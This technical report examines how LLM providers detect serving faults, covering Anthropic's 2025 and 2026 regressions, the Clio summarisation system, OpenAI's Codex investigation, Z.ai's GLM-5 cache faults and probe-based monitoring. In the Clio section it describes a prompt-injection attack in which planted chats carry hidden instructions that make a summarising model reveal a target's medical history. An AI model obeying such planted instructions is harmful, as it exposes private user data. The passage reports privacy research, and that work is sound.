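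| Summaries of many conversations | May show more dissatisfaction, but no cause | May show a cluster of complaints about foreign characters | May show more dissatisfaction, but no cause |
| Records of server and software version | Link complaints to the long-context servers | Link complaints to the misconfigured TPU servers | Link complaints to the new code, and to batch size if recorded |

Engineers get the most detail from conversations that users agree to share. During the November 2026 dispute, Anthropic asked affected users for their session identifiers, which they could find with a command in Claude Code. Infobae reports that the company said the identifiers would let it determine whether the old restrictions or overcaution had caused the problem. But users report only what they notice. A programmer whose function sorts 10 October before 2 October may not discover the mistake for weeks.

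An automated check can examine every answer and report only a total. Anthropic's test for unexpected characters could work this way on live traffic, although the normal count would not be zero because some people ask for translations into Thai. Protecting privacy is also fairly easy with a count, since changing a total of 800 by a few units at random can hide whether any one person contributed without making the total much less useful. The main weakness is that someone has to think of the right thing to count. The check might also have changed the result for the top-k fault, since that bug behaved differently when engineers switched on debugging tools.

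Anthropic built Clio, the system described by Tamkin and colleagues, to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. It works in stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
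4. A final check removes summaries that still contain private information, and analysts see the rest.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

That test measured how well Clio identifies topics, which is a different problem from finding faults. Anthropic has also used Clio for a more similar problem, finding safety filters that blocked too much or too little. But a serving fault can affect conversations on any topic, so grouping by topic would scatter the bad answers across thousands of groups. Engineers would need to group conversations by what users said had gone wrong.

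The minimum group size could also hide a rare fault. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of 100,000 conversations and one in 20 of the affected users mentions it. Clio would discard the resulting 40 conversations if the minimum were 50, the example figure in *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026). A sample of one million would contain 400 such conversations and cost about $490 at the same rate.

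Another limitation is that the published Clio results exclude business customers and all API users, whereas the corruption fault was on servers for the Claude API. Anthropic might be able to apply Clio more widely, depending on its agreements with those customers. It described Clio eight months before the 2025 faults, but its postmortem does not mention using it.

The summaries may also be less private than they look. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real chats from a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and submitted many chats designed to be grouped with the target's. These chats contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the target's details. The attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false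 results.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and in August 2026 presented a pilot that lets outside researchers use it for studies. The company reported that independent testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit ignored attackers who can both plant conversations and see the results. The danger should be smaller when engineers use summaries to look for faults, because an attacker would need to see the summaries and the company would have no reason to publish them.

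The system can record which server and software version produced a response without using the text. It gives each response an identifier and stores it with the time, model, server pool, chip type, software version and perhaps batch size. When a user presses "thumbs down", the identifier connects the complaint to that record.

An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally receives 1,000 complaints a week, and misrouted requests attract complaints four times as often as others. When the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the expected numbers are:

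| | Without the fault's effect | With it | Increase in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,000 | 1,024 | 0.8 |
| Complaints about the misrouted 0.8% of requests | 8 | 32 | 8.5 |

The fault doesn't show in the total number of reports, but it is obvious when engineers break the reports down by group, and would be even if they had to search more than a hundred groups. They should count each user only once, because sticky routing could lead one person to complain a dozen times.

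Providers need to keep these records long enough to trace a fault to its start. The routing fault had been running for 30 days when Anthropic deployed the first fix, so a provider that deleted its records after two weeks could not have traced the fault back to 5 August. Records linked to an account also reveal when and how much someone uses the service, although this is much less sensitive than the conversations. The records show only where the bad answers came from, so an engineer still has to work out what went wrong there.

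### Whether privacy was the main obstacle

Anthropic says its privacy controls prevented engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce bugs. The company is in the best position to know, and the explanation is plausible, especially for the corruption fault, which an engineer could have noticed by reading one affected answer. The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, because customers generally like to hear that engineers cannot freely read their conversations.

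But Anthropic treats privacy as the lesser problem. Its postmortem introduces the reliance on noisy evaluations with the words "More fundamentally", and then mentions the lack of a clear way to connect complaints with changes. The faults also suggest that access to conversations would have solved only part of the problem. A misrouted conversation contains a poor answer but doesn't identify the server that produced it. Anthropic failed to reproduce the top-k fault on Sonnet 4 even after seeing it on Haiku 3.5. An automated count could have found the corruption fault without anyone reading a conversation.

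Missing instrumentation therefore looks like the bigger obstacle, though the servers may have recorded enough data. Anthropic later published the shares of requests and of Claude Code users that the routing fault had affected. To calculate those figures, it must have had records of where requests went, or some way to reconstruct them, and been able to group them by user. In August it apparently lacked a tool for comparing those records with the complaints. It has since promised to build better tools for investigating users' feedback without sacrificing privacy.

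## Later cases at OpenAI, Z.ai and Anthropic

Just over five weeks after Anthropic promised better tools for following up complaints, OpenAI introduced such a tool for Codex as part of an investigation into complaints about that product. Anthropic and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published similar investigations in 2026. Most of the faults had different causes from those of August 2025, so they help test whether the same explanation applies to other cases.

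### OpenAI's Codex investigation

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. Tibo (2025), writing for OpenAI's Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that neither staff use of Codex nor its top-line metrics immediately showed evidence of a problem. OpenAI announced an investigation on 24 October, assigned a group of engineers to it full time for the following week, and published the results on 31 October. The engineers found several small faults and some changes in how people used Codex, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

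The team began with the feedback command. Version 0.50, which OpenAI released the day after the announcement, let users label a report as a bug, a good result or a bad result and add a description. Engineers could then trace the conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model. Anthropic apparently lacked this link between complaints and servers in August. OpenAI also publicised the command, because it needed enough reports to notice an anomaly in any one cluster or type of hardware. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

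Engineers also removed over 60 feature flags and started removing another 80. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release, often for only some users, so two people with the same version of Codex could be running different code. To reduce such differences, OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that customers used.

The team then ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware and noticed slight performance problems on some older machines. It also trained models to predict hourly user retention (roughly, whether people kept using Codex) from details such as Codex version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. This analysis gave some support to the evaluation results, and OpenAI took the older hardware out of service.

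Retention is an attractive signal because it covers every user without requiring them to submit feedback or anyone to read their conversations. But people stop using a programming tool for many reasons, including having finished their work. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the effect or the evaluation scores, so outsiders can't tell how many complaints were due to the old machines. The evidence may have been enough to justify retiring some hardware but not to identify a main cause.

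Codex compacts a conversation that has nearly filled the context window by asking the model to summarise it, clearing the window and continuing from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. The percentage of sessions that used compaction was also growing. OpenAI changed the code to avoid summarising summaries, and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

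Average quality can fall in this way even if nobody changes the service. Suppose that 80% of sessions succeed without compaction and 65% succeed with it. If the share of sessions with compaction grows from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate drops from 78.5% to 75.5%. A benchmark with a fixed set of short tasks would not show this drop. A canary comparison would also miss it, because users in both groups would have the same new habits.

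Users were also connecting Codex to more external tools, although the number of turns and tokens per session had held fairly steady for several weeks. Tool descriptions take up space in the context window, so the added tools may have contributed to the rise in compaction. Tibo doesn't make that connection, but does recommend simple setups and short conversations.

Users also complained that tasks were taking much longer, while OpenAI's measurements showed that latency had improved over time. In a few user-submitted conversations, the model kept retrying a task with a longer timeout, the limit on how long it waits for a program to finish. Each server response could arrive promptly even as the whole task took longer, so timing individual requests would not reveal the delay.

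The closest match to Anthropic's 2025 faults was an OpenAI bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug produced token sequences that were unusual for the model, and some answers then switched language mid-sentence. In OpenAI's example, an English explanation of some code ends in Korean. The company believes the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team seems to have found the bug in the code before matching it to the complaints.

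Engineers found no cause in the other areas they suspected. They reviewed more than 100 past changes to the Responses API, which converts Codex's requests into tokens, and compared the tokens that different versions had sent to the model over several months. They found two extra newline characters around the section describing the available tools, and concluded that these were harmless. Comparing tokens is much more precise than running an evaluation, because the same request should always produce the same input tokens. Engineers can therefore investigate any difference without first checking whether it is noise.

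### A slowdown that the investigation missed

Codex had another serious regression throughout the investigation. The developer John Zachary Fitch writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that it shipped on 1 October 2025 and remained for 99 days, until he reported it on 8 January 2026. It slowed programs that Codex ran on users' computers, but there is no evidence that it made the model's answers worse.

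A program that Codex starts would normally inherit the user's environment variables, settings that tell software, among other things, where to find its libraries. From version 0.43.0, Codex deleted some of these settings at startup as a security precaution. A program that relied on them might then fail to find its fast mathematics library and switch to a slower one, or run its calculations on the CPU instead of the GPU, often without an error message. In Fitch's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds with the settings missing, about 11 times as long as the 0.239 seconds it took with them restored. He also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for GPU work, but gives no timings for those.

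OpenAI's records support the main claim. In its release notes for Codex 0.80.0, OpenAI says the missing variables caused slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanks Fitch for his detailed investigation. The start date is also plausible, because OpenAI's *codex-process-hardening* (2025), which describes the code that deleted the settings, dates from 28 September, when version 0.43.0 was still in testing. In the explanation attached to its *fix*, OpenAI cites an earlier issue alongside Fitch's, so he may not have been the first to report the problem. OpenAI also says there that engineers had added the deletion as a precaution, without a known security issue in mind.

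Other parts of Fitch's account are harder to accept. His page is partly an advertisement for his skills, with a section headed "Recruiter-Relevant". He writes that a specialised team at OpenAI investigated for weeks and gave up without finding a root cause, but Tibo describes a group that worked from Monday to Friday and found several causes of a broader set of complaints. The regression remained after that investigation, though OpenAI has not said that anyone was looking for it.

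It would have been easy to overlook because the code ran only in release builds, the versions that users receive. OpenAI's engineers had switched it off in debug builds, which developers use while writing software, so that it wouldn't interfere with debugging. According to Fitch, it also ran before Codex's logging started. OpenAI's October evaluations covered every version from 0.40 onwards, including versions from before and after the change, but Tibo reports no regression from them. If the test tasks didn't depend on the deleted settings, they would have run just as fast as before.

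Some complaints about slow tasks may nevertheless have come from this regression. At the ratio Fitch measured, a calculation that normally takes 20 seconds would take nearly four minutes. If the model had set a two-minute timeout, it would have stopped the program and retried it with a longer timeout, much as Tibo describes. Neither Fitch nor Tibo makes this connection, and it could explain complaints only from users with affected setups.

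Bolin's *fix* (2025) to the same security code, dated 8 December, addressed a crash that was much easier to report than the slowdown. A user found that Codex stopped working when an environment variable contained characters it couldn't decode, and the error message included the variable's name. The slowdown produced no such message and remained in Codex for another month.

### GLM-5 under heavy load

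*Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving* (2026), a blog post by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), describes a fault that appeared only when the company's servers were busy. Users of its GLM-5 models had reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex programming tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, an unsigned summary of the post, Z.ai's investigation took weeks, and the service was handling hundreds of millions of calls a day from programming agents.

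The engineers couldn't reproduce the problem in a standard test environment. They simulated production conditions, adjusted the balance between the machines that read prompts and the machines that write answers, and increased the load. Bad outputs then appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests.

The main fault involved the KV cache, the stored record of earlier text that lets a model continue without processing the whole conversation again. Z.ai's prompt-reading machines create this record and copy it directly into the memory of the answer-writing machines. The summary doesn't give the exact sequence of events, but the repair suggests something like this:

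1. A prompt-reading machine starts copying the record for request A into a slot on an answer-writing machine.
2. The service ends request A early, and the answer-writing machine frees the slot.
3. The machine gives the same slot to request B.
4. The rest of A's record arrives late and overwrites part of B's.
5. The model continues B's answer from a mixture of the two records.

On a quiet server, the slot would probably stay empty long enough for the late data to do no harm. On a busy one, copying takes longer and another request needs the slot sooner. This would explain why ordinary tests missed the fault, even when they used the same weights and prompts. Z.ai fixed it by making the answer-writing machine wait to reuse a slot until it received confirmation that all copying had finished or had never started.

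A second fault had a similar cause. Servers sometimes began a calculation before they had finished loading the stored record it needed, so engineers added a step to make the calculation wait. traeai's summary of an article about the post, published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, also attributes the problems to these two timing errors. Both summaries depend on Z.ai's own account.

The engineers used a measurement that the servers could collect during normal operation to find bad answers. Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The server keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one the main model rejects and discards the rest.

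When the stored record was wrong, the main model rejected most of the drafts, and the output tended to contain garbled text or rare characters. When the model got stuck repeating itself, the next token was easy to predict, so it accepted almost all of them. Z.ai therefore set its servers to stop generating if the average accepted length fell below 1.4 once an answer had passed 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate rose above 0.96.

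This method avoids two of the problems that made the 2025 faults hard to detect. It checks each answer separately, so normal answers don't dilute the abnormal ones, and it doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. Dashboards can also track quality faults by counting the bad responses it stops.

The thresholds probably catch only severe failures. If the server normally keeps three tokens per check, a 1,000-token answer takes about 333 checks. A single stray Thai word, as in Anthropic's corruption fault, might spoil one or two of those and change the average number kept per check by less than 1%. Fluent but incorrect code might not change it at all. The rule could also stop good answers, because some legitimate output, such as a long table of zeros, is very repetitive. The summary gives no false-alarm rate, but if the rule wrongly stopped 0.01% of 200 million daily responses, it would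 stop 20,000 good answers a day.

Its figures for the repair also need caution. It gives the rate of bad outputs as over 0.001% before the main fix and below 0.0003% after it, but three to five in 10,000 is 0.03% to 0.05%. The engineers may have raised the rate by deliberately overloading the test system, or the summary's percentages may be wrong. On a service with 200 million calls a day, a rate of 0.001% would mean about 2,000 bad outputs a day, while 0.03% to 0.05% would mean 60,000 to 100,000.

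Z.ai then spread the layers of the KV cache across several GPUs to save memory. The company reports that this raised throughput by 10% to 132%, with the largest gains on long requests. The change should also relieve some of the pressure that exposed the faults. But the new design sends data between GPUs while they are calculating, so engineers again have to make sure the data arrives in time.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

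In April 2026, Anthropic traced another month of complaints to three changes in its products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, says the changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, but not the API. The products were sending the model different settings, less of its earlier reasoning, or a different instruction. The model's weights hadn't changed, and the serving infrastructure was working normally.

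| Change | Models | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Caching bug | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Prompt line limiting length | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

As in 2025, the effects overlapped and looked like general, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first, it had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

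The first change was a deliberate reduction in Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Some users had found that Opus 4.6 on high effort could think for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. Its evaluations had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss acceptable. The company told users about the change and later made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort after more complaints and now calls the change the wrong tradeoff.

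The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model has access to the reasons for its previous edits. Anthropic also caches the processed prompt for a while, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached copy would be gone anyway, so engineers decided to delete the older reasoning once, when the user returned.

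A bug repeated the deletion of Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn. If a programmer came back from lunch and exchanged ten more messages with Claude, by the tenth the model had only the most recent block of reasoning instead of the whole afternoon's. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even reasoning from the current task could disappear. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool.

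Each deletion also changed the prompt, so later requests could not use the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some people reported reaching their usage limits too quickly. A count of cache misses in resumed sessions might have revealed the bug without anyone judging an answer. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had such a metric. Sessions that had never been idle for an hour would have diluted the increase in cache misses in a service-wide average.

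Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug from Anthropic's staff. One changed how the servers queued messages, but only for employees, so the service they used differed from the public one even if they ran the same program. Anthropic doesn't explain how this experiment interfered with the bug. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tried the external build.

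Anthropic has promised that more staff will use the exact public build. That should help, but it would not have removed the server experiment, and the second experiment also hid the bug in external builds. To reproduce what a customer saw, an engineer needed the same program, the same server settings, the same experiments and a session idle for more than an hour.

The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. A test that completes a session in a few minutes would not have triggered it unless the test simulated the hour-long gap. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its automated review tool on the faulty code, along with the related code repositories, and the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew which changes were at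 fault and hasn't said how often the tool raises false alarms. Opus 4.7 also wasn't available until three weeks after the bug shipped.

The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations showed no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

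An evaluation should have caught this much more easily than the 2025 routing fault, because the instruction was in the prompt every time. If the 3% means three percentage points, the earlier formula for paired tests suggests that about 600 tasks would have been enough if the two prompts gave different results on 5% of tasks, or about 2,400 if they differed on 20%. The original evaluations may have been too small or contained the wrong kind of task, but Anthropic hasn't published the details. One drop among many evaluations could also be a false alarm, but a similar drop on two models makes that less likely.

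Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it has also promised gradual rollouts and a waiting period for problems to emerge. It says users who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

### Where the 2025 explanation holds

Most often, faults were missed because tests did not reproduce the conditions of real use. The GLM-5 fault appeared only when a server was busy, one Claude Code fault only when a session had been idle for an hour, and the Codex slowdown only with particular settings on the user's computer. The faults at Z.ai and in Codex's sampling code were also harder to find because they affected a small share of use. But that can't explain the delay in catching the problems with Claude Code's prompt line or its lower reasoning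 effort, which applied to everyone who kept the default.

These cases can't show how often each layer of detection fails. Companies write public reports after users complain, and rarely about faults that a test stopped before release, so user reports will look more useful in the table than they would in a complete record. None of the later accounts describes the result of a canary release, so the third column includes other pre-release tests.

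| Case | Internal evaluations | Canary or other release tests | Aggregate metrics | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three faults, 2025 | Missed them | Missed them | Gave no clear warning | Led to the investigation after several weeks |
| Codex: old hardware, compaction and sampling bug | Found the first two only after engineers split the tests by hardware and number of compactions | No result published | Top-line figures gave no immediate evidence | Led to the investigation |
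| Codex: deleted library settings | Tests across versions showed no regression | No result published | Latency figures showed no general slowdown | Led to the fix after 99 days |
| GLM-5: KV cache faults | Standard tests missed them, and a simulation under load reproduced them | No result published | No result published, but a speculative-decoding signal identified bad answers | Led to the investigation |
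| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | Showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted | Internal testing also showed a slight loss | No result published | Led Anthropic to reverse the change |
| Claude Code: caching bug | Missed it at first | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use missed it | No result published | Helped engineers find it |
| Claude Code: prompt line | The first set missed it, and a broader set showed a 3% drop | Weeks of internal testing missed it | No result published | Contributed to the investigation that found it |

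## Continuous evaluation on production systems

In its September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality evaluations that run continuously on production systems, and better tools for following up on user reports. It also expected some of these tools to help it fix later faults faster.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic has published very little about how it carried out these plans. When users complained about Claude Code in the spring of 2026, Anthropic says it could "immediately" confirm that its API and inference layer were unaffected. If so, its engineers probably had a better check than in August 2025. But the company doesn't describe the check, and engineers could have drawn the same conclusion from an absence of complaints by API customers. The improvements Anthropic announced in April were mostly for Claude Code, and it gave no update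 on the continuous evaluations. Its advice on testing AI agents mentions using production monitoring and A/B tests (comparing groups of users who receive different versions) for Claude Code, but also gives no details.

Anthropic's status notices show that it detects ordinary errors quickly. On 16 June 2026, requests to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models began failing at 17:23 UTC, and the error rate reached about 10%. *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) dates the first public notice to 17:29, six minutes later.

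A fault in January 2026 is a closer comparison because it also involved load balancing and server configuration. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), a configuration mismatch between servers made the load balancer spread traffic unevenly and overload some of them. Users had about two hours of errors and degraded service across two incidents, whereas the 2025 routing fault went 30 days before its first fix.

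Anthropic says it has added safeguards against such mismatches. An obvious one is a program that compares settings across servers. It might also have caught the misconfigured TPU servers of August 2025, unless every server had received the same wrong setting.

### Probes and the route they take

Anthropic has not described its system, so the following design is inferred from what detecting the 2025 faults would have required. It starts with probes, which are test requests with expected results that travel the same route as users' requests.

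*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends a "golden set" of 50 to 200 test cases, small enough to run after every change. The advice is for companies that build applications on top of a model, but a provider could use it too. A set of that size finds only large problems. By the earlier formula for paired tests, 200 tasks with 5% disagreement can reliably reveal a drop of about 5 percentage points, and 50 tasks a drop of about 10. Either size would have been enough to detect the drop in one of Commey's experiments, where adding generic rules to a prompt cut a small model's passes on a document-based test from 26 out of 30 to 9.

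The test set should include questions that the model always answers correctly, which help detect rare, severe faults, and questions whose results vary, which help detect slight, widespread ones. Engineers could find the second kind by looking for answers in which the most likely token is only slightly more probable than the next. Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work that used this margin to analyse which answers were likely to change.

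Probes should be sent from ordinary customer accounts to the public address, because staff accounts may receive a different service, as Anthropic's did during the server experiment of spring 2026. Each probe also has to open a new conversation, because with sticky routing, hundreds of messages in one conversation might all go to the same server. Each probe should begin with new text, such as a random serial number. Providers store processed prompts for reuse, so a repeated probe could skip part of the calculation it was meant to test.

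Probes that enter this way go wherever the load balancer sends them, so they mostly test the busiest servers. To cover the rest, the provider needs another stream of probes, sent directly to every combination of model, chip, server pool and context length. Sending ten probes an hour to each of the 120 combinations in the earlier example makes 1,200 an hour. Direct probes would find a faulty configuration that rarely receives traffic, but not a routing fault.

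The system should record the server, chip, software version and batch size for every probe, the same details that would help engineers trace complaints. If a server meant for long contexts answers a short probe, engineers can identify the routing fault from the record alone, even if the answer looks good.

### How many probes are enough

If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, 373 independent probes have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The calculation is the same as for an engineer trying to reproduce a complaint. The table applies it to other shares of affected requests that companies have published, assuming the provider sends 373 probes an hour to the affected model on each platform.

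| Fault | Affected share | Probes for a 95% chance of a hit | Time at 373 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, worst hour on Anthropic's platform | 16% | 18 | 3 minutes |
| Routing, early August on Anthropic's platform | 0.8% | 373 | 1 hour |
| Routing, peak on Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% | 1,663 | 4.5 hours |
| GLM-5 under simulated heavy load | about 0.04% | 7,488 | 20 hours |
| Routing on Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | over 748,000 | over 83 days |

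The misrouting on Vertex AI lasted about 20 days, so the probes would have had at most a 50% chance of encountering it at least once. Very few users encountered it.

A probe that reaches the wrong server is useful only if someone can recognise that it did. Of 373 probes in early August, about three would have gone to the wrong servers. If probes succeeded 60% of the time on those servers instead of the usual 80% (the invented figures used earlier), the misrouting would add 0.6 failures to the roughly 75 expected anyway. That total typically varies by about eight through chance alone.

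If the model otherwise never gets the probe questions wrong, a single failure would stand out, but the wrong servers would still answer many of the questions correctly. If those servers failed one question in five, the provider would need 1,871 probes, or about five hours, for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. It would need only the original 373 if it checked which server answered each probe.

### Three kinds of check

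Task scores are the broadest check because any fault that makes the model less useful should eventually lower them, if the tasks resemble what users do. Nobody has to guess in advance what the fault will look like. Task scores are also the slowest check to reveal a fault, because of the noise and dilution described earlier.

A detector of plainly wrong output is much faster. It can look for characters from a script that the request gives no reason to use, or run generated code through a parser, which checks whether the code is grammatically valid. Commey suggests logging the same automatic checks in production as in pre-release tests, so that a gap between the two can signal a problem. These checks need little enough computation to run on every answer, but they miss mistakes in well-formed output, such as valid code that sorts dates in the wrong order.

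The most sensitive check is probably a numerical comparison with a trusted reference, a version of the software that engineers have good reason to believe is correct. It could work like this:

1. A production server answers a probe and records the probability of each token it chooses.
2. A reference machine reads the prompt and the finished answer together, and calculates the probability that it would have given each of those tokens.
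3. Software compares the two sets of probabilities.

Random sampling doesn't affect the comparison, because the reference processes the same answer that production gave. A 1,000-token answer provides 1,000 comparisons. The reference also needs fairly little compute. *LLM-42* estimates that processing existing text is typically one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than generating it.

The two machines will never agree exactly, but a serious error can be much larger than the differences caused by rounding. In experiments by Cooper and colleagues, changing the GPU typically shifted the log ratio of the top two tokens' probabilities by about 0.06. The fault in the invented Thai example would change the log of the token's probability by about 11, nearly 200 times as much.

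Some companies already make a similar comparison when they train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. One program generates the answers and another recalculates their probabilities for training. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment that measured the divergence between the two programs, where zero means exact agreement. In one run, the divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. In another, which did not correct for the mismatch, it spiked at about the same time as training collapsed. A provider could set an alert above the normal level, but it would need to check each alert because some spikes are harmless.

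This comparison checks the probabilities, but the top-k fault occurred afterwards, when the software chose a token. To catch that kind of fault, engineers can also check whether the sampling rule allowed the chosen token. With a top-p threshold of 0.99, if the leading token has a probability of 0.995, the rule discards every other token, so a server that chooses one of them has made an error. Generated code contains many positions where only one token makes sense, so this check should apply often.

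If the reference uses the same compiler as the production servers, it may have the same bug. Anthropic's short test program for the top-k fault gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which suggests that a slow but independently compiled version would make a good reference. Engineers also have to update the reference when the model changes, and if they copy whatever is in production, they could copy a fault into it.

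### Nondeterminism and batch-invariant computation

Ordinary serving software can return different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most likely token. This rules out, in practice, the simpler check of sending the same prompt every hour and raising an alert if the text changes. Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

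Such differences arise in a working service because the batch size changes, as described earlier. People often blame them on the thousands of calculations that a GPU runs in parallel, which may finish in an unpredictable order. This explanation is incomplete, because Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

When a batch is too small to give every processing unit on the chip a complete sum to calculate, the software may split a sum among several units and combine the parts. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. Batch-invariant routines add in the same order for every batch size, and with them all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

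The cost is speed, because one fixed method can't be the fastest for every batch. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improving one routine. Later results vary a great deal:

| Source | What it measured | Reduction in output per second |
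|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Improved version against default vLLM | 38% |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode, average of several tests | 26% |
| *LLM-42* | SGLang with 11 requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer | 55% |
| Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun* | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, worst case | 74% |

The first two percentages are calculated from published running times. The two largest figures come from researchers presenting faster alternatives, and the models and workloads differ, so the table doesn't show that the slowdown is growing. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and hopes to bring the slowdown below 20%.

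Zhao and colleagues found a way to keep most of the faster routines. Their system reads each prompt alone, then fills every batch with dummy entries up to one fixed size, 256 in their main experiments, so that the chip does not switch methods. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% compared with batch-invariant routines. But with only one active request and a batch size above 64, the system was slower than the batch-invariant version. It therefore suits large offline jobs better than a chat service when traffic is low. The researchers tested repeatability on only 32 prompts per model and up to eight tokens per answer, whereas the Feynman answers first differed at the 103rd token. However, they also required the log-probabilities to match exactly, which can reveal a difference long before it changes the text.

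For a company like Anthropic, even perfect repeatability would be of limited use for detecting faults. Zhao and colleagues do not promise identical results across different chips, versions of the routines or number formats. Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, so it would need a separate set of expected answers for each, and new sets after many software updates. If it used the deterministic mode only for probes, the probes would run on different routines from users' requests and could miss a fault in the routines that serve users.

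Deterministic modes may be more useful once engineers suspect a fault. The top-k fault appeared only at certain batch sizes. If a server always used the same batch size, a fault like that would appear either regularly or not at all, which would make it far easier to reproduce. *LLM-42* also lists isolating bugs that depend on batching as a benefit of determinism.

The *LLM-42* system could also provide a monitoring signal. It generates tokens normally, then replays short stretches in a fixed-size batch and rolls back if the results differ. More than half of the requests in its tests needed no such correction. A sudden increase in corrections might reveal a fault, much as unusual acceptance rates did at Z.ai. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the computation by replaying only when the choice between tokens is close enough for rounding to change it. Replaying the other cases would be more informative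 for finding faults, because rounding can hardly explain a changed token if the original was far ahead.

### False alarms and repeated testing

A test at the 5% level that runs once an hour raises about 438 false alarms a year (8,760 × 0.05), even if the service never has a fault. If the provider runs it separately on 120 combinations, the total exceeds 52,000 a year, or 144 a day, and engineers would soon stop reading the alarms.

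Operators could set a stricter threshold. To average one false alarm a year across the 120 tests run each hour, they would have to alert only on drops of at least about 4.8 standard errors, compared with 1.6 at the 5% level. They would then need about five times as many probes to have the same chance of catching a given drop.

Confirmation runs are a cheaper way to reduce false alarms. When a test fails, the system repeats it at once with new probes and raises an alert only if the repeat fails too. Repeats are rare, so they add little to the cost. Requiring two failures in a row reduces the false alarms from one hourly test to about 22 a year, and requiring three reduces them to about one. However, a test with an 80% chance of catching a fault has only a 51% chance of catching it three times in a row, so the provider would need about two hourly rounds on average to confirm the fault.

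Rerunning a failed probe to confirm the failure can also hide an intermittent fault. Suppose one probe in 373 gets an absurd answer from a faulty server. If the load balancer routes the second probe, it will almost certainly go to a healthy server and pass, and the system would dismiss its only evidence of the fault. The second probe should therefore go to the same server, under a similar load if possible.

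Separate hourly tests also waste information, because several slightly bad hours may never trigger an alert. Engineers could combine the results, but repeatedly applying an ordinary test to the growing total causes more false alarms. With five checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

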